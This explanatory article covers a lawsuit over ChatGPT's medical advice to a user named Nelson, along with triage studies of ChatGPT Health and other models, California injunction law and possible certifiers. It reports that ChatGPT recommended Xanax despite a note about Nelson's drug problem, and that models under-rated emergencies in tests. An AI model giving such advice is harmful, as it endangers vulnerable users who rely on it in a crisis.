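PPC Land reports that the complaint compares the test's respiratory failure cases with Nelson's last hours. Both involve inadequate breathing, but someone having an asthma attack usually struggles for air, while someone who has taken too many depressants may breathe less and less without noticing. The test included no drug overdoses, so it provides little evidence about how ChatGPT Health would answer a question like Nelson's.

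OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse Today, a British publication for doctors. It also said it continuously updates the model. The first objection has some merit, because the researchers told the model to give its recommendation as a single letter, even if it would normally ask questions. They argued that real users' less complete messages would probably make its performance worse, but didn't test this.

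### A repeat with other models

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 cases. It couldn't include ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in the researchers' region. The results on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases depended greatly on how the researchers asked the questions.

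| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

The answers behind the 50% were more careful than it suggests, although the figure appears to confirm the first study. Models typically told patients to get care the same day and to go to an emergency department if a particular sign appeared. The graders counted that as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who checked a small sample considered 20 of 23 answers safe.

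The repeat doesn't fully clear ChatGPT Health. All six models in it recommended emergency care every time they received the original prompt for the asthma case with measurements. ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of 16 variations. It may have done worse partly because it was running on a smaller model, which the first team's log lists as GPT-5 mini.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that in 60% of the free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient had to check or report. That can be sensible if the patient replies, but it works less well for someone who is drunk or sedated. ChatGPT's advice to Nelson on May 31 depended on a condition about other depressants, which it left him to apply himself.

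### Evidence that AI health advice helps

Some results from the repeat study were encouraging. The six models chose an acceptable level of urgency in about 82% of responses to the original prompts. In a single preliminary run, telling GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like a frontline clinician raised its score on the rewritten cases to 90%.

A good answer helps only if the person describes the problem well and follows the advice. In a randomized study published in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 people in Britain. Three models, including GPT-4o, identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario. People using those models identified one less than 35% of the time, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine.

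GPT-4o has done better as an assistant to professionals. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, clinicians who used a GPT-4o tool to check their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI helped run the study. The clinicians could reject a bad suggestion, but nobody was checking what ChatGPT told Nelson.

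OpenAI also describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, and the mother went to a hospital. The story shows that ChatGPT can treat a change in eyesight as a reason to get urgent care, but a single example chosen by OpenAI can't establish how often ChatGPT gets such cases right.

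### What a California court would require

The family could ask for a pause before trial by seeking a preliminary injunction. A California judge would weigh the family's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The family would normally have to post a bond to cover OpenAI's losses if the order turned out to be wrong. Because the product is available to adults across the United States, the bond could be more than the family can afford. Press accounts describe the request in the complaint but no motion for a preliminary injunction.

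After a trial, the judge could order a permanent injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, but only to prevent future harm. In *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005), a state appeals court refused to let a suit over past conduct in California's electricity market go ahead under that law, partly because the plaintiff hadn't shown that the conduct was likely to recur.

The outcome of the request could therefore depend on how OpenAI's wrongdoing is defined. If the wrong was GPT-4o's design, it ended in ChatGPT when OpenAI retired the model, but the family can argue that it continues if it was giving people individual medical advice without adequate testing. Tech Justice Law's complaint for Winters alleges that OpenAI promoted GPT-4o as able to recognize medical crises and direct people to help. OpenAI now makes similar claims about newer models, but the family would need evidence that those claims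 are false too.

They could get some by asking the current product Nelson's last question, with and without connected medical records. The records might help ChatGPT notice a dangerous combination. But ChatGPT already had a note about Nelson's drug problem and still recommended Xanax.

Another obstacle for the family is that the Unfair Competition Law requires a financial loss. Even if Nelson or his parents paid for ChatGPT in 2025, that payment was unrelated to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI released in 2026. OpenAI could argue that someone who has used it should bring this claim instead.

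### Who could certify it

The Food and Drug Administration is the obvious candidate, but whether it regulates software as a medical device depends on the software's intended use, and OpenAI says ChatGPT Health isn't for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI has asked the agency for clearer rules on consumer AI devices. The company argues that testing such a device on every possible disease would be neither feasible nor necessary.

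A university hospital could run the tests instead, but it would need a standard for passing them. The two triage studies show how much a result can depend on the test's format, and one physician's judgment may differ from another's. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend conversations with scripted replies, so that a model can ask questions before it gives its final advice. For a case like Nelson's, the script could withhold the fact that the patient had been drinking unless the model asked.

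The certifier would also have to repeat the work often, since OpenAI changed the models behind its health answers between January and July. California judges can decline that kind of supervision. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of an unfair competition suit over nursing home staffing, partly because the trial court would have had to do a regulator's job. A narrower order would be easier to supervise, such as one requiring OpenAI to test its models on questions about drug combinations before each major update and publish the results.

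### What users would lose

A pause would inconvenience people who use the product to compare lab results or prepare for appointments. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* includes similar tasks among the low-stakes ones that chatbots can help with. Stopping them all because ChatGPT might mishandle an emergency would give up a lot, especially if OpenAI could restrict the riskier advice instead.

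OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. If clinics close on weekends, those hours make up only about a quarter of the week, so most conversations would fall outside them even if usage were spread evenly. OpenAI also counts more than 580,000 health messages a week from parts of the United States that are over 30 minutes' drive from a hospital. Both figures cover ordinary ChatGPT, which these people could still use during a pause of ChatGPT Health.

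If ChatGPT Health were paused, some users would probably paste their medical records into an ordinary chat. OpenAI says it doesn't train its models on connected records or on conversations that use them. Ordinary chats follow each user's general training setting, so people who hadn't opted out could have less privacy than they do now.
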